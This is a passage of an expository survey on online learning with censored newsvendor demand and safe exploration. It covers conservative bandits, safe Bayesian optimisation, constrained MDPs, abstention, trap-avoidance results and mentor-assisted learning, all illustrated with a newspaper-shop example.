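Real demand may have trends and seasons, or change suddenly when a competitor opens nearby. Lugosi and colleagues therefore allow any sequence of whole-number demands up to a known maximum. Their only other restriction is that the market doesn't react to the shop's orders.

Their method compares orders by the difference in their costs, which the shop can estimate despite stockouts. To see why, write the cost of a day as

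h·y − (h + p)·min(D, y) + p·D

A stockout hides only the last term, which is the same for every order.

Each day the shop chooses its order at random, giving higher probabilities to orders with lower estimated past costs. After ordering 50, it updates the estimated costs of all orders up to 50, because it can work out what each would have sold. It divides each order's cost for that day by the probability of having ordered at least that much, to make up for days when it ordered less and could not work out that cost.

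The shop also adds a constant that keeps the estimated costs positive. As a result, while the shop keeps placing small orders, their estimated costs grow and those of larger orders don't. Larger orders then become more likely, so the shop doesn't get stuck placing small ones.

The method also has a tiny chance of picking an order uniformly at random. If demand is at most 100 and costs are 1 and 4, the expected number of such picks is 1/800 over the entire horizon. Nearly all the exploration comes from the shop's uncertainty about which order is cheapest. Posterior sampling also explores in this way.

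Lugosi and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order √(T log T). No method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, even when demand comes from a fixed distribution, so allowing arbitrary demand increases the growth rate by at most a factor of order √(log T). But the theorem's constants are large. With demand and orders between 0 and 100, the bound on average daily regret falls below 22.5, the regret of the shop that stays at 50, only after about a million days. The theorem covers the worst possible sequence of demands, so the shop would probably do much better on an ordinary one.

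In the published version of *On the Hardness of Learning from Censored and Nonstationary Demand*, Lugosi, Markakis and Neu conclude that censoring adds a negligible amount to regret and that ordering more to learn reduces it by a negligible amount. Besbes and Muharremoglu find a larger effect for a different class of demand, where censoring turns a fixed limit on regret into logarithmic growth. When two orders can be almost equally good, telling them apart is so hard that censoring adds little to the worst-case regret. When the best order is clearly better than its neighbours, a shop with full information finds it quickly, so censoring makes a noticeable difference.

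Low regret can still mean high costs when demand changes. Suppose demand is 20 a day for the first half of the year and 80 a day for the second. The best fixed order is 80, which wastes 60 papers a day for the first six months. A shop that always orders 80 has no regret, although switching from 20 to 80 at midyear would have avoided all the waste. Lugosi and colleagues therefore adapt their method to compete with the best sequence of orders that changes a limited number of times. The limit on regret loosens as the permitted number of changes rises.

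### When past orders were too small

All these methods let the shop change its orders as it learns. Kumar and Mouchtaki instead consider a shop that must choose an order from old sales records. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) also consider such a shop and prove that it can learn the best order only if the share of demand below its largest past order reaches the critical ratio. Otherwise, some loss remains however many records the shop has.

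Suppose the shop has a million records, all from days when it ordered 50, and stock ran out on half of those days. It can estimate the distribution of demand below 50 almost perfectly. But the Kaplan–Meier estimator is undefined above the largest past order, which is where the 80th percentile lies. Demand on all the stockout days may have been barely above 50, or it may have been 100. The records would be the same in both cases, although the best order is about 50 in the first and 100 in the second.

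If the shop knows that demand never exceeds 100, it can at least limit its worst-case loss. If it orders y papers, with y between 50 and 100, it may lose up to y − 50 a day when high demand is barely above 50, because all the extra papers go unsold. If high demand is always 100, the shop loses 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 a day for each paper it doesn't stock, or 1.5 × (100 − y) in total. Both losses are 30 a day at an order of 80, and no other fixed order has a lower worst-case loss. Another million records from days when the shop ordered 50 would not change this.

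80 also happens to be the best order if demand is uniform on 0 to 100, but the shop can't confirm that from its records. It can still infer from the frequency of stockouts that 50 was too low, but it can find the best order only by stocking more.

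## Mathematical guarantees for safe exploration

A regret bound limits what a learner loses over the whole horizon, but it can still allow heavy losses in a short period early on. Theorists have therefore proposed conditions that a learner must satisfy while it is learning. These conditions differ in whether good outcomes can offset bad ones, and in how much the learner must know before it starts.

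### Losses limited by a baseline policy

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that earns money from clicks on its website. It wants to try new designs, but it can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any point. The learner must therefore satisfy

reward earned by round t ≥ (1 − α) × reward the baseline would have earned by round t

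in every round t, with α = 0.1 for this company. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget, which must never fall below zero.

Suppose the current design earns 0.5 per visitor on average. Each visitor who sees it adds 0.05 to the budget. A new design might earn nothing, and showing it once would then use up 0.45. The company must therefore show the current design to nine visitors before it can risk showing a new one. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) likewise describes playing the baseline as building a budget that later allows exploration.

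Wu and colleagues build this check into a standard method called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each action and picks the action whose range reaches highest. Their version, Conservative UCB, first calculates what the budget would be if every new design earned only the low end of its range. If that budget is at least zero, the method follows UCB, and otherwise it takes the baseline action. The low end of a good design's range rises as data accumulate, so each trial of the design uses less of the budget. Once the low end passes 0.45, each trial adds to the budget.

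A cruder method would use only the baseline until the budget covers the worst loss that UCB could cause over the horizon. This delays all learning and multiplies the bound on regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and 1/(αμ₀) is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds an amount of order KL/(αμ₀) to the ordinary bound, where K is the number of new designs and L grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues also prove that any method that respects the limit has worst-case regret of at least order K/(αμ₀), even if the limit applies only to the final total.

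The learner needs little prior knowledge beyond an acceptable baseline. If it doesn't know the baseline's average reward, it can estimate that reward as it learns, and the order of the regret bound doesn't change. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to problems where the available actions and their features change from round to round.

But Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to average rewards and holds only with high probability, so bad luck can still push the company's actual revenue below 90%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) places the limit on the rewards the learner actually receives, which is closer to what a company with bills to pay would want.

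Some companies prefer to explore at a fixed rate and analyse the data later. They commonly follow the existing policy most of the time and choose uniformly at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton (2021) examine this practice in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*. Suppose the existing policy picks three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the new policy must earn at least 80% as much. If the company knows nothing about the rewards, all of the existing policy's reward might come from any one action, so each action must keep at least 80% of its old probability. Mixing in uniform exploration then allows probabilities of 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48.

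Zhu and Kveton instead cut each probability to 80% of its old value and divide the freed 0.2 among the least-used actions to even out their probabilities. The resulting probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48 meet the same limit and yield more data on the action that the company knows least about. They prove that no other fixed policy under this limit has a higher minimum probability.

### Which limits a shop can check

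The shop can use a budget too. Suppose its baseline order is 50 and the owner allows an average of 6 per period in extra cost from unsold papers. An order of 80 adds at most 30, whatever the demand, so the shop can place one in every five periods.

The shop can order 80 papers more often if it counts the papers that actually go unsold. After it orders 80, its sales show exactly how many more papers went unsold than if it had ordered 50. The average is 19.5, so the shop can return to the budget about a third of the 30 papers it deducted for each such order, and order 80 on about 31% of days.

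It can't go further, even after the trials have shown that 80 is the best order. Ordering 80 every day would reduce the shop's total cost by 22.5 a period, but it would also add 19.5 a period in unsold papers. That is more than three times the allowance, which limits waste without counting the benefit of turning away fewer customers.

The owner might therefore prefer to limit the total cost, but stockouts hide part of it. Suppose the shop always orders 50 and sells out on half of all days, while demand on the other days is spread evenly between 0 and 50. Its total cost is about 12.5 a period if demand on the sold-out days is barely above 50, and 112.5 if it is always 100. The shop can't tell from its records which case it is in, so it can't check whether its cost is below a limit of, say, 70. It also can't apply the percentage rule to its costs, since 10% of the baseline cost is 1.25 in one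 case and 11.25 in the other.

If the shop never orders less than the baseline would, it can work out the difference in cost between them despite stockouts. It can therefore still check whether its extra cost stays within a fixed limit.

A percentage limit also works if the owner states it in profit. Suppose the shop buys each paper for 1 and sells it for 5, so an unsold paper costs 1 and a lost sale costs 4 in forgone profit. Its profit is 5 for each paper sold minus 1 for each paper ordered, and its accounts record both quantities. An order of 50 earns 137.5 a day on average, so a 10% limit allows the shop to earn 13.75 a day less than that on average. That is enough to order 80 on about 45% of days before the shop knows anything about demand above 50. As the shop becomes confident that 80 earns more than 50, the limit stops restricting it. But if part of the 4 is the loss from customers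 who never come back, the accounts omit that part.

### Expanding a set of safe actions

Requiring every action to be safe is stricter than setting a budget. The safety of action x is a number q(x), and x is safe when q(x) ≥ 0. The learner doesn't know q, but it gets a noisy measurement of q(x) each time it takes an action x.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) explains why the learner needs two kinds of prior knowledge. It must know at least one safe action, or it may fail at the first step. It must also know that similar actions are similarly safe, or it can't judge whether an action is safe without trying it.

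Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turn these assumptions into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for an unknown function at every point, including points the learner hasn't tried. The learner also knows a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast safety can change between actions. It certifies an action x as safe if there is an action z in its current safe set for which

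l(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0

Here l(z) is the low end of the range for q(z), L is the Lipschitz constant, and d(x, z) is the distance between actions x and z. Measurements at z narrow the range for q(z), which can add more distant actions to the safe set.

The shop is an unusually easy case because each extra paper ordered adds at most one unsold paper, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the distribution of demand. Suppose the owner limits average waste to 35 papers a day and starts by ordering 50. The owner records waste for long enough to learn that the average is 12.5. This is 22.5 below the limit, so any order up to 72 must be safe. At 72, average waste turns out to be about 26, which is about 9 below the limit, so orders up to 81 are also safe. The owner can therefore safely order 80 after two steps. In practice, the owner would have to subtract a margin for sampling error at each step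 and might need more steps.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes two groups of safe actions that SafeOpt can try next, called maximisers and expanders. A maximiser might be the best action, while measuring an expander might certify new actions as safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) explains that SafeOpt picks the most uncertain action from the two groups combined. As a result, it expands the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse.

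Turchetta and colleagues avoid much of this waste with an algorithm called GoOSE. Besides the safe set, GoOSE maintains a larger, optimistic set of actions that might still turn out to be safe. An ordinary learning method, which need not account for safety, suggests an action from the optimistic set. If the action is already in the safe set, the learner takes it. Otherwise GoOSE tests safe actions that help to settle whether the suggested one is safe. If it can't certify the suggested action to the required accuracy, it removes that action from the optimistic set, and the method suggests another.

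Sui and colleagues guarantee that SafeOpt converges to the best action it can reach safely, which need not be the best safe action overall. If a wide unsafe gap separates two safe regions, a learner that starts in one may never certify the other as safe. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) raises this objection and proposes a method that avoids the problem but requires stronger assumptions about the initial safe set. The shop has no such gaps, since average waste only rises with the size of the order.

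The Lipschitz constant L is a more serious difficulty outside the shop. If safety changes faster than L allows, the algorithm may certify a dangerous action. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that some popular variants leave out the Lipschitz bound when they calculate the safe set. These variants depend entirely on the uncertainty ranges being right.

### Being able to return

A shop that discards its unsold newspapers starts afresh each morning, but a robot starts each step where the last one left it. A step that is harmless in itself may therefore lead to a place the robot can't leave. GoOSE excludes actions that would leave the learner without a certified way back.

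*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. A Markov decision process models decisions over time. Each action brings a reward and moves the learner to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Many guarantees for exploration assume that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false for a helicopter that can crash.

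In their definition, the learner is recalled at a random time and then switches to a return policy. A way of exploring is safe at level δ if some return policy brings the learner home with probability at least δ. The learner calculates this probability from a prior belief about how the environment works. The belief must link different states, so that the learner can learn about a state before visiting it.

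Defining safety by the average of the possible environments would be simpler but can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot is considering a door that will close behind it. It believes that the door either always opens from the other side or never does, with even odds. In the average environment, each push opens the door with probability 50%, so at least one of ten pushes would succeed with probability 99.9%. The true chance of getting back is 50%, however often the robot pushes. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar counterexample. They also show that it isn't enough for a way back to exist in every possible environment, because the robot may not know which way to take.

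Deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. They use the average environment but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about where each action leads. The algorithm first finds the best policy for returning under this penalty, then the best way of exploring that still meets the required safety level. For the robot at the door, the penalty reduces the calculated chance of return from nearly 100% to zero. The true chance is 50%, so the calculation errs on the safe side, but in other cases the same caution can rule out acceptable exploration.

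The shop faces a mild version of this problem if it sells umbrellas, which keep from day to day. Suppose it tries a stock of 100, orders nothing more, and wants to be back at 50 within two days. The chance of success is 87.5% if daily demand is uniform on 0 to 100, and 50% if it is uniform on 0 to 50. If the shop considers the two ranges equally likely, its overall chance is about 69%, which is below a required level of 80%.

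### Limits on expected cost

Constrained Markov decision processes are now the most common framework for safe reinforcement learning, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Besides a reward, each action has one or more costs, such as damage or wasted material. The learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·cₜ] ≤ d

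where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost in period t, γ is a discount factor that gives later periods less weight, and d is the limit.

The usual way to solve this is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward. The learner then solves an unconstrained problem and adjusts the multiplier λ until the solution just meets the limit. Suppose the shop's average waste must not exceed 25 papers a day. The best order without a limit, 80, wastes 32. If each unsold paper costs 1.66 instead of 1, the critical ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.71, and the best order falls to about 71, which wastes 25. The multiplier is therefore 0.66, which is how much the shop would save, at the margin, if the owner allowed one more unsold paper a day. The limit raises the shop's actual cost by about 2.2 a day.

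The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the baker makes either one cake or none, and nobody wants a cake on 70% of days. Baking every day is cheapest but leaves an average of 0.7 cakes a day unsold. If the limit on that average is 0.35, he should bake on half of all days, chosen at random. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman's 1999 work with showing that, for finite problems, such a policy can be optimal and a linear programme can find it. A linear programme is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its variables here are how often the policy takes each action in each state.

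These solutions require the learner to know how the environment works. A learner without this knowledge can adjust the multiplier from experience, raising it when costs exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. But it may have to exceed the limit before it learns to be more careful, so a guarantee for its final policy doesn't cover the learning period. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the learner to satisfy the limit in every episode. To make this possible, it assumes that the learner starts with a policy that stays below the limit by some margin.

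A learner that meets a limit on expected cost can still far exceed that limit in individual runs, because the limit applies to an average over possible outcomes. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish such limits from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. A robot arm that exceeds its maximum torque once may break, whatever its average torque. Systems often enforce instantaneous limits with a separate filter that blocks or changes unsafe actions.

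### Posterior sampling within a safe set

Posterior sampling has to be changed if every action must be safe. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) study actions described by d numbers in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*. The reward and the safety cost are both sums of these numbers with unknown weights, and the cost must never exceed a known limit C. After each action, the learner gets a noisy measurement of both. It also knows that the action with all numbers at zero is safe.

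The learner estimates the reward weights and the cost weights from its data. It certifies an action as safe only if the action would meet the limit under every set of cost weights that is still plausible. It then adds random noise to the estimated reward weights, with more noise where it has less data, and takes the certified action that is best under the resulting weights. The noise has the same purpose as a draw from a posterior.

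The restriction to certified actions breaks a step in the usual proof of low regret. The proof requires the learner to be optimistic often enough, meaning that the sampled value of its chosen action is at least the true value of the best action. Without a safety limit, the learner picks the action with the highest sampled value, so it is optimistic whenever noise makes the best action look at least as good as it is. With a safety limit, the best action may not be certified yet, and then the learner can't choose it even if its sampled value is the highest.

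For example, suppose an action is a single number, each unit earns a reward of 1, and the best safe action is 80, but the learner has certified only actions up to 50. The sampled reward per unit must be at least 1.6 for the sampled value of 50 to reach 80. If the learner's estimate of the reward per unit is correct and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, only 2.3% of draws reach 1.6. Without the restriction to certified actions, 50% of draws would give a sampled value of at least 80. Doubling the noise raises the 2.3% to 16%.

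Moradipari and colleagues apply the same approach to the general case. They enlarge the noise by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, where L and S are upper bounds on the sizes of the actions and the unknown weights. The learner is then optimistic with at least a fixed probability in each round, and its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, as it does without the safety limit. In the one-number example, the learner would choose 50 with or without the extra noise. When actions have many dimensions, the noise leads the learner to try directions in which it has little data, and measuring the outcomes there enlarges the safe set.

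Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, add noise to the estimated constraints as well as to the estimated reward, which makes each decision much faster to compute. But if the noise is independent for each constraint, any one of them may rule out the best action. If ten constraints each leave it available half the time, all ten do so only about once in a thousand draws. They therefore use a single random draw for the reward and all the constraints. When the draw makes an action look more rewarding, it also makes the action look safer under every constraint.

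An action that looks safe under the noisy constraints may still be unsafe. Gangrade and Saligrama offer three versions of the method that handle such actions differently. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Version | What it assumes | Total breach of the limits | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | The learner knows a safe action | Zero, with high probability | √(d³T), times 1 + Δ/Γ |
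| E-COLTS | Some action is safe with room to spare, but the learner need not know it | At most of order √(d³T) | √(d³T), times 1 + Δ/Γ, plus a start-up cost |
| R-COLTS | Some action satisfies the constraints | At most of order √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

Δ is how much less the known safe action earns than the best one, and Γ is its margin, or distance from the limits. S-COLTS first finds the best action under the noisy estimates, then moves it towards the known safe action until it is certainly within the limits. The smaller the margin, the further it has to move. If the margin equals the uncertainty about the constraints, it may have to move halfway to the safe action. If the margin is four times the uncertainty, it has to move at most a fifth of the way. Gangrade and Saligrama treat the factor 1 + Δ/Γ as a measure of what is lost by always being safe. When Δ is 0.4, the factor is 5 for a margin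 of 0.1 and 2 for a margin of 0.4.

The other two versions may breach the limits, but the average breach per round shrinks towards zero. Unlike a baseline budget, this measure of safety doesn't let the learner offset a breach with extra caution in another round.

### When a cap prevents coverage

All these methods for expanding a safe set require that the outcomes of safe actions give information about actions the learner hasn't tried. SafeOpt assumes that outcomes vary smoothly across actions, and the linear methods assume that the same weights apply to every action. A shop with censored demand can lack any such connection between tried and untried actions.

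Suppose the owner forbids orders above 50. With uniform demand on 0 to 100, the extra cost of 22.5 a period is then permanent. Moradipari and colleagues compare the learner with the best safe action, which here is the best permitted order, so by their standard the shop has zero regret.

The shop can tell from its stockouts that the cap is too low, but not how much it loses as a result. Its records at 50 are consistent with both a loss of almost nothing and a loss of 75 a period, so they don't show whether raising the cap is worthwhile.

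A strong prior can replace some of the missing data. If a shop is certain that demand is uniform on either 0 to 50 or 0 to 100, a single stockout at 50 tells it that the best order is 80, although the cap still rules that order out. But if the shop's prior treats demand above 50 as a separate unknown, its beliefs about how far demand extends above 50 never change. Posterior sampling then keeps drawing environments in which large orders are best, and the cap cuts each of these orders to 50.

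The loss depends on where the cap is. A cap of 70 would cost the shop 2.5 a period, and a cap of 80 would cost nothing. The loss also depends on whether the owner limits average or worst-case waste. A worst-case limit amounts to a cap, whereas a limit of 35 unsold papers a day on average let the shop move from 50 to 80 in two steps.

With the allowance of 6 a period, the shop avoids this trap. In 100 periods, the allowance covers at least 20 orders of 80, each showing whether demand reached 80. The shop would typically estimate the chance of a stockout at 80 to within about 9 percentage points of the true 20%. This rough estimate is enough to show that 50 is far too low. The trials add at most 600 to the cost of unsold papers but reduce the total cost by 450 on average.

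### Searching from the side where mistakes are cheap

Even without a formal limit, a learner may do better to search cautiously if mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. The marketplace wants merchants to check suspicious orders, but doesn't know how much weight a merchant gives its warnings.

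Suppose 25% of orders are fraudulent, and a merchant checks an order if she thinks the chance of fraud is at least 60%. She gives warnings only 70% of their proper weight, so a warning that should raise her estimate from 25% to 75% raises it only to 60%. The marketplace does best to flag every fraudulent order and enough honest ones that 75% of flagged orders are fraudulent. It then flags a third of all orders, and the merchant checks every flagged order.

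The marketplace has to find the 75% threshold by trial. If it aims slightly too high, so that 80% of flagged orders are fraudulent, it flags 31% of orders instead of 33%. If it aims slightly too low, at 70%, the merchant ignores every warning and checks nothing.

Bisection always tests the middle of the remaining range, regardless of this difference. It needs about log₂ T tests to locate the merchant's weight to within 1/T, and a test on the wrong side loses the whole benefit of a warning. Pan and colleagues show that bisection's regret is at most of order log T.

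Their method starts with highly reliable warnings and makes them less reliable in small steps until the merchant ignores one. It then returns to the last level that worked and continues with a much smaller step. The step size begins at 1/2 and is squared each time, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Within each phase, the many small losses add up to no more than a constant, and at most one test fails. With a million rounds, the method needs six phases, so at most six tests fail, whereas bisection needs about 20 tests, any of which may fail. Regret over T rounds grows only as log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can make it grow more slowly.

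"Safe" here refers to the marketplace's own payoff. The method puts no limit on the harm to merchants, who check more honest orders as the warnings become less reliable.

The result also depends on the merchant responding consistently, so that one response to a warning shows for certain which side of the threshold the warning was on. For the shop, by contrast, one stockout at 70 is only weak evidence that 70 is too low. The shop's payoff also doesn't drop suddenly near the best order. With uniform demand, orders of 70 and 90 each cost 2.5 a period more than an order of 80, but only the larger order lets the shop see demand between 70 and 90.

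## Limits on safe learning when harm cannot be undone

A shop that tries a larger order knows beforehand the most it can lose, because each extra paper costs it at most 1. A baseline budget requires such a limit, because a learner can set aside enough to cover a loss only if it knows how large the loss could be.

Many learners face potential harm that has no upper limit. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. They also describe a hopeless case in which a learner has two untried actions, one with unlimited gains and the other with unlimited losses, and can only guess which is which. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption that gives the learner some information about an action before it tries it.

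### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut assume that the learner has a fallback action. Suppose a hospital program adjusts drug doses. For each patient, it can either commit, applying its own dosing rule, or abstain, leaving the standard dose in place. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount.

The program also has a measure of how far each patient is from the kind of patient its rule was designed for. The rule works for familiar patients, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the program abstains, it doesn't learn how the rule would have performed, just as a lender who refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the borrower would have repaid it.

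Suppose the chance that a patient is more than r units away is 1/r, for any r of at least 1, and committing earns 1 minus the distance. Patients between 100 and 200 units away are half as common as those between 50 and 100, but committing does them about twice as much harm. Each doubling of the distance adds about the same amount to the expected loss. Since the distance has no upper limit, a program that commits on its first patient, whoever that is, has an infinite expected loss. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can happen whenever the average distance is infinite. It can also happen if the program first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. Standard bandit methods run this risk because they try every action at least once at the start.

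The program must therefore take distance into account, but caution can also lose reward. Suppose it will see 1,000 patients, all 1,000 units away, and L is 1. The rule might still work at that distance and earn 1 per patient, or it might earn −999. If the program never commits, it forgoes 1,000 in the first case. If it commits even once, it loses 999 in the second. At even odds, its expected regret is about 500 or more whatever it does. Liaw and Plaut use this two-action argument to prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinear regret) if the distance of the inputs grows in proportion to that number.

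The two mistakes in this example have almost the same regret. If the loss of 999 stands for a death, few hospitals would consider it about as bad as missing out on a thousand slightly better doses.

Liaw and Plaut's method always abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar inputs. The region's radius is ln T, which is 6.9 for 1,000 patients and 13.8 for a million. The method divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the data show that committing there does harm. SafeOpt, by contrast, avoids an untested action until there is evidence that it is safe. Liaw and Plaut's method can commit in untested cells because a mistake inside the region causes a loss of at most about L·ln T, which is small compared with T.

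For inputs described by n numbers, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·q

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and q is the share of inputs outside the trusted region. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the benefit forgone outside it. If inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero.

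It may do so very slowly. If n = 1 and L + σ² = 1, and we ignore the constant factor the bound leaves open, the first term is larger than T until T reaches about 24 million, while a program that always abstains never has regret above T. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the first term's average per round takes 8 times as many rounds when n is 1 and 4,096 times as many when n is 10.

A hospital can often check the fallback action before it uses the program, since it has records of patients on the standard dose. A car on a motorway has no equally harmless fallback. The constant L is harder to check, because data on treated patients can show that L is too small but not that it is large enough for patients unlike any the hospital has treated. The radius of the trusted region doesn't depend on L. If L is 1,000 and the expected number of patients is a million, a single mistake near the edge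 of the region could cause a loss of almost 14,000.

The trusted region grows with the time horizon T because a given loss matters less over a longer horizon. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model is reparable if T is large enough. The model therefore covers very large losses, but not harm that no number of later successes could offset.

### The danger of guaranteed optimality

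In other problems, a mistake is irreversible because it leads into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learners that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, which means they eventually do as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard is lenient in that it compares a learner only with the best it could do from its present position. A robot stuck at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if no action would help.

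Cohen and colleagues prove that even this lenient guarantee is dangerous. Under certain assumptions, the learner will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose any real chance of destroying itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation. Being unable to destroy itself doesn't limit a chess program, but a capable machine in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities to reach that state.

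To illustrate the proof, suppose a shop has placed 50 huge orders on credit, each with a 0.1% chance of bankrupting it, and the results have been ordinary. One computable environment is identical to the real one until the 51st order, after which the shop earns the highest possible profit forever. The shop's records fit both environments equally well. If it never places the 51st order, it falls short of the optimum forever in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of orders, so the shop must keep placing them. Its chance of surviving 1,000 orders is 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is about 0.005%.

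This result depends on several assumptions:

- The guarantee covers every computable environment, including absurd ones like the 51st-order world. A learner with a guarantee only for newsvendor problems has no reason to place the order.
- The learner's prospects in the real environment don't approach the maximum possible reward. If they did, it could stop exploring because it would have nothing left to gain.
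- Opportunities for destruction keep recurring in situations that the learner could recognise, and the risk each time stays above some fixed level.
- Time is unlimited. The theorem gives no date by which the learner will be destroyed, so it doesn't show that a learner with a short working life is in danger.

Posterior sampling has such a guarantee, in that its average shortfall tends to zero. The learner repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and acts as if it were the real one, keeping to each draw for longer than the last. If the prior includes the 51st-order world, that world keeps some probability for as long as the shop avoids the order, so the shop will eventually draw it and act as if it were real. The method is harmless in the newsvendor problem, where the prior contains only distributions of demand.

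A learner that maximises expected reward under its prior can avoid this outcome by ceasing to explore. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action yields a reward of 0.5 per period. The other yields 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The learner assigns a 50% probability to this date never coming and 25% to its having already come, and it discounts each period by a factor of 0.9. Trying the second action at the start raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875 per period. But if that action still yields 0 in period 100, the learner's probability that it will never yield 1 is 102/103. Another trial would then lower the expected reward to at most 0.455, so the learner stops trying that action.

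If the date comes later, this learner never finds out, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, though Cohen and colleagues regard its behaviour as reasonable. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against requiring optimality in every conceivable environment, but it doesn't show that every capable learner must destroy itself.

### Asking a mentor for help

A learner can avoid trying dangerous actions if someone else knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the learner ask a mentor before it acts. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

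Total regret must tend to zero here, which is much stricter than requiring the average regret per round to do so. A catastrophe risk of 1/√T per round shrinks to zero as the horizon T grows, but over 10,000 rounds it makes a catastrophe almost certain.

The learner must also decide when to ask the mentor for advice. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can reuse advice in similar situations. If it follows advice the mentor gave in another situation, the risk of catastrophe rises by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They prove that even under this assumption, and with a perfectly safe mentor, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can cause a catastrophe with probability close to 1.

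For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The interval is divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. The wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks for advice 1,000 times gets it on at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It picks the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

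A further assumption rules out such cases, namely that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in problems without catastrophes. For example, the mentor could be a driver who brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is below some fixed distance unknown to the learner, provided that the gaps don't cluster too closely around particular values.

The learner gives each policy in the class a weight, which it lowers whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor's advice, and it usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor for advice at random times, and whenever the drawn policy proposes an action that the mentor hasn't recommended in any sufficiently similar situation. The weights limit how often the learner makes mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

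With two actions and inputs described by n numbers, regret over T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. If constant factors are also ignored, a learner with n = 1 asks questions in 10% of a million rounds and has a regret of 0.01. With n = 10, it asks in 72% of the rounds and its regret is still 0.52. The guarantee is therefore of little use for complex tasks unless the learner can describe them with a few numbers.

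Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. But a mentor can be checked beforehand only to a limited extent. A mentor who has handled 3,000 cases without a catastrophe could still have a risk as high as about 1 in 1,000 per case, at 95% confidence. It is also hard to verify in advance that the mentor's policy belongs to the assumed class. The method can be used without knowing L, but nobody can calculate the remaining risk without knowing L.

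Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to learners that can't start again and whose actions affect their later situations. They measure regret by comparing the rewards that the learner and the mentor would each earn from the same starting point, so a learner that enters a trap still incurs regret even if it then acts as well as the trap allows. Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. If a trap lowers the learner's reward by a fixed amount in every later round, the probability that the learner falls in early must therefore tend to zero as T grows, or regret would grow in proportion to T.

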